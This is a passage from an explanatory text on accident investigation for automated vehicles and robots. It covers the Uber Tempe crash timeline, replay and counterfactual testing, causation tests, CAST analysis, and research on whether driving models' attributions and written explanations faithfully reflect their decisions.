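| Seconds before impact | Label | What the system predicted or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No predicted path |
| 5.2 | Other | Object stays where it is |
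| 4.2 | Vehicle | Object stays where it is |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Object travels along the lane to the SUV's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Several changes between vehicle and other | Prediction switches between staying still and travelling along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Object stays where it is |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Object travels along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Object stays still, partly in the SUV's lane; the SUV plans to steer around it |
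| 1.2 | Bicycle | Object is in the SUV's path; the system holds back braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | An alarm sounds and the system plans to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | | The operator turns the steering wheel |

The system predicted an object's path from its previous positions and a typical goal for that kind of object, such as following the lane. Whenever the object's label changed, the system discarded the previous positions. It then had no record of Herzberg's movement across the road, so it usually predicted that she would stay where she was. If a label lasted long enough for the system to build up a new series of positions, it predicted that she would travel along the left lane, as a vehicle or cyclist normally would.

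The lane widths in the final report suggest that the pedestrian walked about 30 feet in the 5.6 seconds before impact, or a little over 5 feet a second. If the software had kept her positions from the first 1.7 seconds, it could have projected her into the SUV's lane almost four seconds before impact. Even with the correct label, it might not have predicted that she would cross, because it did not assign the goal of crossing to pedestrians who were away from a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing only by continuing to detect the person as a pedestrian and measure their movement.

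When the system recognised the emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, it did not brake. Uber had programmed it to wait one second whenever a situation called for very hard or very abrupt braking. This gave the software time to check for a false alarm and the operator time to take over, but the operator received no warning when the delay began. If braking within the system's limits could still prevent the collision after the delay, the car would brake. Otherwise it would sound an alarm and slow gradually, but it would not brake hard to reduce the severity of the impact. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, from the same investigation, a communication delay makes it unclear whether this slowing began before the operator took the wheel. The SUV hit Herzberg at 39 miles an hour, and the operator braked 0.7 seconds later.

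#### Comparing the recordings with the street

The timeline describes how the software represented the road, and investigators have to compare that with the road itself. Video from the SUV's forward cameras may not be enough for this comparison. It shows Herzberg emerging from darkness only about two seconds before impact, so a viewer might conclude that no human driver could have seen her in time.

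Four days after the crash, police drove the same SUV towards an officer who was standing in dark clothes with a bicycle, at the same time of night. The driver could see the officer from 637 feet away, but that is a maximum, because the driver was moving at 5 miles an hour and knew to expect someone. NTSB investigators who were present found the road much better lit than it looked in the video. The test showed that the camera had captured less than a person could see.

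The operator's statements also conflicted with the records. She told investigators that her personal phone was in her bag and that she had been using the tablet operators used to report problems. The tablet's log showed that she had not touched it for 19 minutes. A camera showed her looking down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34% of the time the SUV was moving on public roads, and for most of the last six seconds. The phone was outside the camera's view, but streaming records showed that a television programme was playing on her account throughout the trip.

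| Conclusion | Record that supports it | What would be uncertain without the record |
|---|---|---|
| The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact | Radar and lidar detections with times | Whether the sensors had missed her |
| It kept discarding her earlier positions | Labels and predicted paths at each change | Why the car did not slow for an object it had detected |
| It held back braking for a second | Start and end of the delay | Whether the software decided late or the brakes failed |
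| The operator was looking down | Video from the camera facing her | Whether she had been watching the road |
| She was probably watching a show | Streaming records and the tablet's log | Whether she had been working on the tablet, as she said |

These records show the steps that led to the crash, but not why the label kept changing, which depends on the software's internal processing.

### Replaying the recorded inputs

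At the NTSB's request, Uber supplied a playback of the sensor data and the vehicle's motion, which investigators used to build the timeline. A playback displays what the car recorded, whereas a *replay* feeds the recorded sensor data into the software again. Engineers can use a replay to examine values the car calculated but did not save, or to find out what a modified version of the software would have done.

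A replay can produce a different result from the original event even when the software is the same. A tracker's output depends on what it detected earlier, so a replay that starts ten seconds before the crash may lack information the car had. Message timing can also differ. If a radar message arrived late because the computer was busy, the planner may have acted without it, but a replay on a faster computer could deliver the message on time.

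The calculations can also vary slightly from run to run on parallel hardware, because the order of the additions can change and rounding makes the result depend on that order. For example, a common number format has too few digits to represent 100,000,001. A computer using that format gets 0 if it adds 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracts 100,000,000, but 1 if it subtracts first. The differences are usually tiny, but they can determine whether the car acts on a detection if its score is very close to the threshold.

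The greatest difficulty arises when the modified software acts differently from the original. If it brakes three seconds before impact, the next image should show the view from farther back, but the recorded image still shows the view from the car's original position. From then on, engineers must simulate the sensors, the car's response and the behaviour of everyone nearby, such as a pedestrian who might stop or run on hearing the brakes.

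To check a replay, engineers should first run the unchanged software and compare its labels, positions and commands with those in the car's log. They should decide beforehand how large a difference they will accept, and repeat the run many times. Suppose a taxi failed to brake on the road, but the original software brakes in 60 of 100 replays. The replay may be missing something, or the taxi may have failed to brake by chance. Comparing intermediate values helps engineers tell which. If the replayed detections differ from the logged ones long before the braking decision, missing or altered input is more likely.

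Engineers also need to check the simulated vehicle, which they can do by comparing its stopping distances with brake tests at the crash site. In Tempe, police found through such tests that the SUV could brake at an average of 0.92 times the acceleration of gravity, considerably harder than Uber's software allowed.

### Changing one factor at a time

A *counterfactual test* checks whether changing one factor would have changed the outcome. The table combines three tests from the Tempe investigation with a rough calculation from the logged speeds.

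| Change | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The operator watches the road | NTSB analysis of sight lines and braking tests | 2 to 4 seconds to react, probably enough to avoid or soften the crash |
| Volvo's emergency braking stays on | Volvo's simulation of 20 variations | No collision in 17; impact below 10 miles an hour in 3 |
| Uber's software of September 2018 replaces the original | Uber's simulation | The car brakes more than 4 seconds before the original impact and avoids Herzberg |
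| The one-second delay is removed | Rough calculation | Impact at about 31 miles an hour instead of 39 |

When the NTSB considered what an attentive operator could have done, it took into account that drivers in a curve seldom look far outside their lane. The SUV left the curve 3.9 seconds before impact, and the agency calculated that the operator could have stopped in time if she had braked fully within the next 1.9 seconds. This estimate seems cautious, because at 44 miles an hour and the braking rate that police measured, the SUV needed about 70 feet to stop and had 243. That would have left her about 2.6 seconds to begin braking, if the brakes took effect at once.

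Volvo's simulation tested the SUV's built-in emergency braking, which Uber had switched off during automated driving. Uber did this because the two companies' radars could interfere with each other and because the brakes had no rule for handling conflicting commands. Volvo varied Herzberg's walking speed and angle to account for the uncertainty in the video. In the 17 variations without a collision, slowing the SUV gave her time to walk out of its path.

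The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and Volvo had an interest in a good result. The SUV was travelling at roughly 43 miles an hour, the highest speed at which Volvo's system was designed to respond to pedestrians. However, independent tests by Thatcham Research, a British organisation that tests cars, gave similar results. Thatcham recreated the conditions in Tempe on a closed course, using the same model and a dummy with a bicycle, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it. The simulation's 17 successes out of 20 do not mean an 85% chance of avoiding the real crash, because nobody knows how likely each variation was.

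Uber's test of its later software is weaker evidence about any single cause, because several relevant things had changed at once. According to the NTSB's technical report, the September version kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed, treated crossing away from a crosswalk as a possible goal, and no longer delayed emergency braking. It also included other changes, and the successful result does not show which change was responsible. Uber's engineers also knew about the crash when they prepared that version, so avoiding this collision is little evidence of how well it would handle others.

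Testing one change at a time can be misleading too. Uber's software limited how quickly braking force could build up, so the car took more than a second to reach the full braking it was permitted. If the software had kept this limit but started braking immediately, 1.2 seconds before impact, the SUV would still have hit Herzberg at about 31 miles an hour. If it had kept the delay but let the force build faster, the result would have been almost the same as in the actual crash, because only 0.2 seconds remained. Both changes together would have reduced the impact speed to about 22 miles an hour. Uber made both after the crash. Predicting her path correctly would have mattered more, because the car would have had several seconds to slow down.

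### The but-for test

Lawyers call this way of testing a cause the *but-for test*. A factor is a cause if the harm would not have happened without it. In the Tempe crash, Herzberg would probably have lived if the operator had been attentive, if the software had predicted her path, or if Volvo's emergency braking had been on. She would also have lived if she had not crossed there. The test therefore identifies several causes but does not show which was most important.

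The but-for test can also miss causes. Suppose a taxi's detector fails to find a pedestrian at the same moment that its brakes fail. Repairing only one of them would not have prevented the collision, so by this test neither failure caused it. In the 1980s the legal scholar Richard Wright proposed a different test, under which a factor is a cause if it was a necessary part of some set of conditions sufficient for the harm. The failed detection, together with the pedestrian's position and the taxi's speed, was enough to cause a collision whether or not the brakes worked. The brake failure, together with the same conditions, was also enough, so both failures count as causes.

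Chance creates another problem. Suppose engineers find that a replayed taxi hits the pedestrian in 90 of 100 runs with the original software, but in only 20 with a modified version. If the modification never causes a collision in a run that would otherwise have been safe, the probability that it would have prevented this collision is

(0.90 − 0.20) / 0.90 = 78%

This is more informative than a yes or no, but it depends on the runs representing the real uncertainty about the event.

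The test also needs a definite alternative. "The operator pays attention" could mean glancing up every few seconds or watching the road without a break. A more demanding alternative makes it easier to count the operator's actual behaviour as a cause.

Investigators choose among the causes partly according to their purpose. The NTSB named the probable cause as the operator's failure to monitor the road because she was distracted by her phone throughout the trip. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing causes, along with Herzberg's crossing and Arizona's insufficient oversight. But the report also concludes that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures. If so, much of the danger would have remained with a different operator.

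The criminal cases focused on liability. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, and in 2023 the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment. For preventing the next crash, it makes more sense to prioritize causes that could affect many trips and that someone can correct. By that standard, the software's discarding of a person's earlier positions ranks high because it happened in every car with that software.

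### The Santa Monica collision and a modelled driver

On 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo car struck a nine-year-old girl near a school in Santa Monica, California. Waymo wrote in *a commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that its car detected her as soon as she began to emerge from behind a tall SUV, and braked from about 17 miles an hour to under 6 before contact. Blad quotes the company's estimate, from its "peer-reviewed model", that a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 miles an hour.

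Waymo's researchers have published a model that fits this description, called NIEON ("non-impaired, eyes always on the conflict"). It models a sober driver who is already looking at the hazard and whose reaction time depends on how quickly the situation becomes surprising. If this is the model Waymo used, it sets a higher standard than the average driver, who is sometimes distracted.

The claim implies a fairly small difference in reaction time: if both drivers brake at 7 metres per second squared, the modelled person starts braking about 0.3 seconds after Waymo's car. This is plausible, but checking it would require knowing when the girl became visible, when each driver began to brake, and what settings the model used.

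The comparison also assumes that the human driver arrives "in this same situation", which implies the same speed and position. A careful driver might have approached more slowly because children were getting out of cars nearby. Speed makes a large difference here, since the distance a car needs to slow down depends on the difference between the squares of its initial and final speeds:

- slowing from 17 to 6 miles an hour: 17² − 6² = 253
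- stopping from 15 miles an hour: 15² = 225

If Waymo's car had been travelling at 15 miles an hour and had braked just as hard from the same point, it would have stopped before reaching her. This calculation uses Waymo's own speed figures and assumes steady braking. So Waymo could be right that its car reacted better than an attentive person would have at the same speed, and a person driving more slowly could still have avoided the collision.

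The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary account from March, confirms the initial speed of 17 miles an hour. It places the crash in a school zone with a 25-mile-an-hour limit, about 40 feet past the end of a 15-mile-an-hour zone. It does not give the car's speed in the slower zone, its speed at impact, a comparison with a human driver or a probable cause.

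The description of the scene also changed. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), the document that opened its investigation five days after the crash, describes the child running from behind a double-parked SUV. Using video from the school and the car, the NTSB found that five vehicles had queued at a stop sign, and that the child got out of the fifth and ran between it and the Chevrolet Suburban in front. This matters for the counterfactual because a driver passing a queue outside a school at drop-off time has reason to expect a child to get out of one of the vehicles.

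Police said the child had crossed outside the crosswalk and away from the crossing guard, according to Axios' *Feds investigating after Waymo robotaxi hits a child near a school* (2026). That may help explain the collision, but it does not determine how fast a car should pass a school. NHTSA is investigating whether Waymo's car used appropriate caution given the school, the time of day and the children nearby, a question that Waymo's model of a driver's reaction does not address.

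### Looking for missing controls

Nancy Leveson, whose objections to safety cases centred on confirmation bias, also developed the *Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes* (STAMP), in which safety is a matter of control. A controller, which may be a person, a program or an organisation, acts on something according to its picture of the situation, and feedback keeps that picture up to date. An accident can happen when a control is missing, comes too late or is based on a wrong picture, even if every part works as designed.

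*Causal Analysis based on System Theory*, or CAST, applies this model to an accident that has already happened. Leveson's handbook from 2019 divides the work into five steps:

1. Collect the facts, and identify the hazard and the safety rules that the system should have enforced.
2. Draw the control structure, showing who could control what and what feedback they received.
3. Examine each controller's part in the accident, and ask why its actions seemed reasonable at the time.
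4. Look for weaknesses across the whole structure, such as poor communication or pressure to save money.
5. Recommend changes, assign responsibility for them and check whether they work.

The third step is meant to counter hindsight. An investigator who knows that the operator was watching a show may stop there, but under CAST the investigator also has to ask why the company relied on someone it rarely checked. Applied to the NTSB's facts, the method gives a picture like this:

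| Controller | Missing or inadequate control | Information or belief behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Driving software | Slowing for a person crossing the road | Lost her earlier positions whenever the label changed |
| Operator | Watching the road and taking over | Had completed the route 73 times with automation; heard no alarm until 0.2 seconds before impact |
| Supervisors | Regular checks for phone use | Seldom reviewed the videos, usually only after someone reported a problem |
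| Uber's managers | A second operator, backup braking and a formal safety plan | Thought a simpler tablet let one person do both jobs |
| State of Arizona | Review of the test plan | Required no application for tests with a person in the car |

Most of this information came from interviews, policies and personnel files. For example, Uber's test fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times. Its operators routinely met pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks, and the company used moving dummies to train them for it, but the software was not designed to account for such pedestrians. At the time, the division had no dedicated safety manager.

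The supervisors also had evidence of a wider problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018, video checks found 18 operators breaking the rule against phones, and Uber dismissed nine of them. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's videos before the crash. About five months before the crash, Uber had stopped sending a second person in each car. That person might have noticed the danger or discouraged the operator from watching a show.

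CAST and a search for one root cause lead to different recommendations. If the root cause is the operator's distraction, the remedy would probably be to dismiss her and repeat the rule about phones. CAST also suggests monitoring operators during the drive, restoring the second operator and keeping Volvo's braking on. Uber did all three before it resumed road tests in December 2018. It overcame the obstacles to using Volvo's system by changing its radars' frequency to prevent interference and working with Volvo on rules for conflicting brake commands.

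CAST needs access to a company's staff and documents, which an injured person's lawyer may not have. Two analysts may draw the control structure differently, and a long list of weaknesses can leave a company unsure what to repair first. CAST avoids ranking causes by blame, and it does not estimate how much each missing control contributed. Investigators can estimate this with counterfactual tests when they can simulate a control's effect, as with automatic braking. The effect of a better safety culture is much harder to simulate.

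### Staged robot accidents

Investigators of accidents with home-care robots have little experience to draw on, whereas road investigators have decades of crash reconstruction. In *What Could Possibly Go Wrong?*, Winkle, Jirotka and colleagues (2020) proposed staging an accident to learn what a robot accident investigation needs. A main purpose was to develop the ethical black box of Winfield, one of the researchers.

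In one scenario, an 85-year-old woman lives with a robot that should call for help if she stops moving. A neighbour finds her on the floor while the robot wanders about, and bruises on her legs suggest that it may have run into her. Investigators have to determine whether the robot caused the fall, made matters worse or failed to call for help.

The researchers planned to stage the accident in a laboratory flat in Bristol with a real robot, so that the recorder would produce realistic data. An actor would play the woman. The people playing the neighbour and the paramedic would know they were in a role play about care robots. Nobody would tell the neighbour about the accident beforehand, and the paramedic would treat the visit as a normal emergency call. Both would explore the scene freely and then write statements. An outside team with experience of accident investigation, care robots and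 supported housing would receive the statements and the recorder's data. The team would have one day to report what it thought had happened and why, while the researchers filmed its discussions.

The paper presents a plan, so it contains no findings about how well the team did or which data it needed. It identifies problems that a car accident investigator would rarely face. The robot may rely on sensors elsewhere in the home, so a recorder inside the robot could miss an important input. Conversations between the robot and its user may also be crucial evidence, and collecting them would mean recording what the user says in her own home.

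In a staged accident, unlike a real one, the organisers know what happened and can compare it with the team's conclusion. But one exercise with one team could not show how much the recorder helped. The researchers could test that by giving some teams only the witness statements and others the recorder's data as well, then comparing how often each group identified the true sequence of events. A laboratory exercise would still leave out some of the hardest parts of a real investigation, such as a manufacturer that withholds data or a witness who fears being blamed.

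## Explaining why a learned component decided as it did

Suppose a driverless taxi hits a woman in a long raincoat at dusk. The timeline shows that the detector returned no box for her, although a person can see her in the same camera images. The planner and the brakes worked as designed for an empty road. When investigators rerun the detector on the stored images, it misses her again. They now know which component failed but not why, and that question can have four kinds of answer.

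| Kind of answer | What it might be in this case | How to look for it |
|---|---|---|
| Input features | Her coat hid her legs | Feature attribution, edited images |
| Training data | The training images contained hardly any long coats | Training-data attribution, retraining |
| Internal processing | Early layers picked up her outline, but later layers lost it | Probes, changes to internal values |
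| Design choice | The plan for collecting images did not mention clothing | Company documents, comparison of designs |

All four answers could be true at once. An engineer repairing the detector will probably care most about the training data, while a court may care more about the collection plan.

### Which parts of the image mattered

*Feature attribution* assigns each part of the input a number for how much it contributed to an output. The simplest methods use the gradient, which for an image measures how much the output changes when one pixel changes slightly. For the function f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the gradient is the two weights, w₁ and w₂. In a network the gradient differs from image to image, so a program calculates it for each image and displays the large values as bright areas on a *saliency map*.

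When a detector misses a pedestrian, it outputs no box for investigators to explain. They therefore have to choose a candidate that the software discarded, such as a box around the pedestrian that scored 0.31 when the threshold was 0.5, and map which pixels affected that score. If the map is brightest around the hem of her coat, they may suspect that her hidden legs kept the score low.

Such a map can look convincing and still have little to do with what the network learned. Julius Adebayo and colleagues proposed two tests for this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). The first replaces a trained network's weights with random numbers and compares the maps before and after. A network with random weights has learned nothing about pedestrians, so a useful map should change a lot. The second compares the map with one from a network trained on shuffled labels. According to the review *Gradient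 based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), two popular methods, guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, are insensitive to both the weights and the training data. A map that only traces edges will outline a person whether or not the network used that outline. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applies both tests to detectors like the taxi's.

Sanity checks for saliency maps are not conclusive either. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the images used, and that guided backpropagation passed a modified test with several objects in each image. Passing shows that a map depends on the model's weights, but not that the map is correct, because nobody has a correct map to compare it with.

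Some limits on explaining a model's decisions are mathematical. Integrated Gradients and SHAP, two widely used methods, estimate how much each input feature contributed to a model's score by comparing the input with a baseline, such as a black image. Both methods are *complete*, which means that the contributions add up to the difference in score between the input and the baseline. They are also *linear*, which means that if one model is the sum of two others, each feature's contribution is the sum of its contributions in those two. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved that for moderately rich classes of models, such as neural networks, any complete and linear method can fail to beat random guessing about how a model behaves.

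A feature's contribution may not show how the score would respond to a small change in that feature. Suppose the score depends only on the coat's brightness, and is 0.20 at the baseline and 0.31 for the actual coat. Completeness requires the method to give brightness a contribution of 0.11, whether a slightly lighter coat would raise the score to 0.60 or lower it to 0.10. Investigators can find out which by lightening the coat in the image and running the detector again. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this direct approach of defining the question precisely and then evaluating the model repeatedly.

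Features that usually appear together are also hard to rank by importance. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), a preprint with a machine-checked proof, shows that no ranking of such correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at the same time. Because of underspecification, copies of the detector may rely on different features, so no single ranking fits them all. This matters less for explaining one crash, since the taxi ran one particular copy, but the explanation may not apply to the next version.

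Attribution can still provide useful warnings. *Can Attribution Predict Risk?* (2026) found that attribution patterns across six camera views correlated with the errors of three driving planners and helped predict collisions. The method needs too many runs of the planner to work in real time, but that matters little when investigating a crash afterward.

### Editing the image

To test the idea about her legs, investigators can edit the last 100 images before impact and run the detector on each version. They might get results like these:

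| Edit | Images in which the detector finds her |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Coat shortened to show her legs | 88 |
| Coat lightened but still long | 11 |
| Equally large edit to the wall beside her | 2 |

These results would support the explanation about legs much better than the one about a dark coat. The edit to the wall is a control, because any editing may leave marks that affect the network. The 100 images show almost the same scene, so investigators should repeat the test with other people in long coats. If possible, they should stage the test on a track with a dummy in each coat, which avoids image editing.

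Even a clear result may not identify a single cause. Moving the woman a metre to the left, away from a dark wall, might also make the detector find her. The miss would then depend on the coat and the background together.

Researchers now use edited images to study whole driving models. *What Do They See?* (2026) removed objects one at a time from 210 scenes and measured how far the model's predicted trajectories moved. It compared all the trajectories the model might produce, because comparing only the closest pair would partly reflect chance. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) used a tool that erases an object along with its shadow and reflections. The researchers discarded scenes where a trace remained, such as the red glare of a removed car's tail lights.

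### Which training data were responsible

The most direct way to measure the effect of one training image is to remove it, train the network again and see what changes. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) notes that this is usually infeasible. Testing each of a million images this way, at one day per training run, would take about 2,700 years.

An *influence function* estimates the result without retraining. Let f be the detector's score for the woman, n the number of training images, and ℓ the network's loss on one of them, which measures how wrong its answer was. Removing that image changes the score by approximately

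(1/n) · ∇f · H⁻¹ · ∇ℓ

Here ∇ℓ measures how the loss on that image changes with each weight, and ∇f measures the same for the woman's score. The matrix H measures how strongly the training data as a whole constrain the weights. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) uses the same approach to connect a robot's performance with individual training examples.

The calculation ranks the training images. Near the top, investigators might find images in which someone forgot to label a person in a coat, which would have taught the network to ignore such people. To test the ranking, they can retrain the network once without the highest-ranked images and once without a random group of the same size, then compare the results.

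Developers need to repeat each training run several times because the result depends on the random seed as well as the data. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, argue that attribution methods should likewise predict how the data change the whole range of results. The estimates can also be wrong because the formula assumes a training procedure that the developers did not use. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (2026) improved agreement with real retraining by matching the formula to the training algorithm, but warns that users still cannot tell how large the error is in their own estimates. *PAD* (2026) reports that researchers have done little work on the value of individual driving examples, partly because the training loss does not directly measure how well a car drives.

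Influence functions have a more basic limitation because they rank only the images that developers collected, and the suspected cause is a lack of images of people in long coats. Investigators can count the long coats in the training set, but a low count does not prove that the shortage caused the miss. A better test is to train ten networks with 500 extra images of people in long coats and another ten with 500 extra images of ordinary pedestrians instead. If nine of the first ten detect the woman and only two of the second ten do, that is good evidence that the lack of long-coat images caused the miss.

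### What happened inside the network

The network calculates millions of intermediate values between the image and the list of boxes. A *probe* is a small classifier that detects a particular kind of information in the values of one layer. If a probe can detect a person at the woman's position in layer 10 but not in layer 30, the network probably lost the information in between. However, a probe can find information that the network never uses.

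Changing the internal values gives stronger evidence. Engineers can run the network on the edited image with the short coat, copy some of its internal values into a run on the original image, and see whether the missing box appears. If values from around her legs restore the box and an equal number from elsewhere do not, the values from around her legs affected the decision. This locates a step in the calculation, but people may still be unable to describe what that step does.

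Another common method is to examine *attention*, the weights that some networks use to combine information from different parts of their input. In *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) studied language models they had trained to drive. When one of these models produced its trajectory, its final layer gave about 27% of its attention to text about the car's speed, past positions and route, 19% to reasoning the model had just written, and less than 2% to the camera images. Because attention alone does not prove that the images were unimportant, the researchers also trained a version with no images. It scored 92.9 out of 100 on their planning test, compared with 92.6 for the version with images.

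### Which design choice allowed it

Most evidence about design is in documents. Investigators can look at the image-labelling instructions, the choice of threshold, the results of release tests, and any staff objections. They can also test some choices. For example, a threshold of 0.3 would have been low enough to keep the box around the woman, and investigators can count the false alarms it would have caused.

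A choice that affected the whole of training is harder to test. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) compared two driving models built on the same general-purpose model. One answered 64% of questions about causes in traffic scenes correctly and the other 55%. The paper attributes the difference entirely to the rewards used in training. That is plausible, but the models came from separate projects that may have differed in other ways. To isolate the effect of the rewards, someone would have to train both versions with everything else unchanged.

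### Models that write out their reasoning

*Vision-language-action models* take in camera images and produce both a trajectory and text, such as "Slow down because the lead vehicle is braking". A recorder could easily store this text as an explanation of the vehicle's action. However, the explanation can sound reasonable without being *faithful*, that is, without reflecting what actually produced the action.

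Investigators should first check how the model connects its text to its trajectory. The survey *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) notes that some models produce both from the same visual features, without making the trajectory depend on the text. In other models, the text comes first and feeds into the trajectory. Researchers can test those models by replacing the text while keeping the images the same.

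Song and colleagues replaced the decision in their model's reasoning with an incompatible one from another scene, and its planning score fell only from 92.56 to 92.39. Removing information about the car's speed, past positions and route lowered the score to 54.56. The test scored plans over only three seconds, though, and a car can often do well for that long by continuing as before. Reasoning might matter more in an emergency.

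By contrast, Lin, Zhou and colleagues at the Chinese carmaker Li Auto found a very strong effect in *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026). When they gave their model incorrect reasoning, its score on navigation decisions fell from 72.14% to 11.84%. They then had the model choose an action before explaining it, which improved its driving. An explanation written after the action cannot have caused it, even if the explanation is accurate.

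Manalu and colleagues tested four models to separate the effect of a sentence's meaning from the effect of its wording. They measured how much more the trajectory moved when they changed the meaning than when they paraphrased the original sentence, and compared that difference with the effect of blanking the cameras. The largest difference was 19.5% of the camera effect, in Nvidia's Alpamayo-1.5. In two other models, AutoVLA and ORION, deleting the text or replacing it with filler had a larger effect than most changes to its meaning.

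They also checked whether the car's direction matched the unedited text. It did in 187 of 202 scenes for AutoVLA, but in only 71 of 155 for Alpamayo-1.5, slightly worse than a coin toss. The measure is rough, since a car that nudges left around a lorry may return to its lane before the trajectory ends. Still, the typical endpoints for "left" and "right" differed by only one centimetre.

Agreement between text and action does not establish a cause either. In *VLADriveBench*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) at Uber found that ORION's text agreed with its driving in 74% to 100% of cases, depending on the situation. One text made the car plan to travel 0.437 metres less over three seconds. When the researchers shuffled its words into nonsense, the effect was almost identical, at 0.429 metres. Repeating the single word "depicts" nearly doubled the effect. The text affected ORION's trajectory,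 apparently regardless of its meaning.

In the same tests, Alpamayo-1.5 responded to the meaning of text. On an empty simulated road, text about a car ahead made it travel 20.1 metres less in 5.9 seconds. Nguyen and colleagues treat this effect as an upper limit, because the model had learned from real images and probably relied less on the unfamiliar simulated ones. Manalu and colleagues measured a smaller effect on real images, which would fit that explanation.

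Developers can train models to give more consistent explanations. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) checked whether the scene, description, justification, decision and trajectory were consistent with one another in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* Depending on the training method, 25% to 61% of outputs passed every check. They stress that a faithful explanation must pass, but that a model can also pass while choosing its action in a way its explanation doesn't describe. Their best model responded properly in both text and trajectory in only about five of 66 scenes with an artificial hazard, such as a falling cyclist. Alpamayo-1.5 did so in about three, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

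A change in the explanation can still be a useful warning. In *Lost in Fog*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) added noise, fog and lighting changes to 1,996 scenes. When an earlier Alpamayo model's explanation changed, the model's trajectory shifted 5.3 times as far, on average, as when the explanation stayed the same. This is an association, since a badly degraded image may change both the explanation and the trajectory. An unchanged explanation does not prove safety. *Seeing Is Not Steering* (2026) describes earlier work in which small image changes led the same model into collisions without changing its explanation.

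Good performance does not show that a model's explanation of its decision is correct. Across 13 models, Chembu and colleagues found almost no correlation (−0.1) between trajectory error and accuracy on questions about causes. *RFEval* (2026) found that accurate answers from general reasoning models are neither necessary nor sufficient for faithful reasoning.

If the taxi's model had written "Keep lane since the road ahead is clear", investigators could report that the text did not mention the woman. To test whether the text affected the planned path, they could replace it with "Stop for the pedestrian ahead" and rerun the model. If the path stayed the same, correcting the text would not have saved her. If the model now planned to stop, the text could affect the path, but investigators would still have to explain why the model wrote the wrong text.

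### How much explanation to demand

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in a 2019 article that people should stop explaining black-box models after the fact and use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions. An explanation that matched a complex model perfectly would be as complex as the model, so any simpler one must be wrong in some cases. She also disputed that interpretable models are generally less accurate. For data with meaningful columns, such as age and number of previous arrests, short rules are often about as accurate as complex models.

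Her case is harder to make for cameras, because a single pixel has no useful meaning. Rudin's group built an image classifier that compares parts of a bird with parts of training photographs and displays the matches, but people may not see why the network rates those parts as similar. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) described a classifier designed so that people can trace its output to patches of the image. Its maps changed greatly when the researchers randomised its weights, so it passed Adebayo's test. But classifying a photograph is much simpler than finding every person in a street, and neither example shows that an interpretable detector could match the best opaque ones.

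In 2019, the philosopher Alex John London argued against requiring medical AI to explain its decisions. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they still don't fully understand how lithium works. Evidence that these drugs helped patients justified their use. London adds that plausible theories have led doctors to use harmful treatments, so an explanation can create false confidence. He would allow an opaque system only for specific tasks on which tests had shown it to be reliable.

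Testing a model only for accuracy on past cases can miss a dangerous error. In the 1990s, researchers trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, and one learned that asthma lowered the risk. Asthma patients in the data did die less often, because hospitals gave them intensive care. If a hospital had used the prediction to send asthma patients home, some of them could have died. The model was accurate on past patients, and researchers noticed the problem because they could read the rule it had learned. A proper trial might also have revealed the problem, but only after exposing patients to the risk.

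London's argument works best when a trial can measure the outcome that matters. Researchers can test a network that reads eye photographs against specialists on thousands of patients, but a taxi's rarest failures take too long to measure before deployment. Reliability figures also don't explain individual failures. The family of the woman in the raincoat could know that the detector finds 99.9% of pedestrians and still not know why it missed her.

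John Zerilli and colleagues objected in 2019 that people demand more from machines than from each other, since human decisions are often opaque too. In an experiment that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They strongly favoured the pair on the right, but they explained their choice by its quality, and nobody mentioned its position. A driver who says "I didn't see her because of the glare" may likewise be guessing.

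This is a good reason not to require a complete account of every calculation, which no driver could give. But there are good reasons to ask for more than a driver's statement. Investigators can replay a network's last five seconds with a different coat, thousands of times and with little effort, which they cannot do with a driver. The answer is also more valuable because it applies to the whole fleet.

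### What an investigator may claim

The wording of a finding should match the test behind it. For the woman in the raincoat, the possible claims run from a reproduced failure to a hypothesis:

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The detector missed her and misses her again on the same input | The exact images and software version, with repeated runs |
| It would have found her if her legs had been visible | Edited images with controls, preferably confirmed by a staged test |
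| More training images of long coats would probably have prevented the miss | Several retrained networks, compared with a control group |
| This network generally relies on legs to recognise people | Similar results for many people and scenes, supported by changes to internal values |
| The coat may have confused the detector | A saliency map, a low count of coats in the training data, or the model's own text |

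The last claim is only a hypothesis, but it suggests what to test next. A report should also state which other explanations the tests did not rule out, such as the dark wall behind her. Retraining requires the manufacturer's data and computers, so outside investigators can often establish only the first two claims. If the manufacturer does the retraining itself, it and the investigators should agree on the control group and the measure of success before seeing any results.
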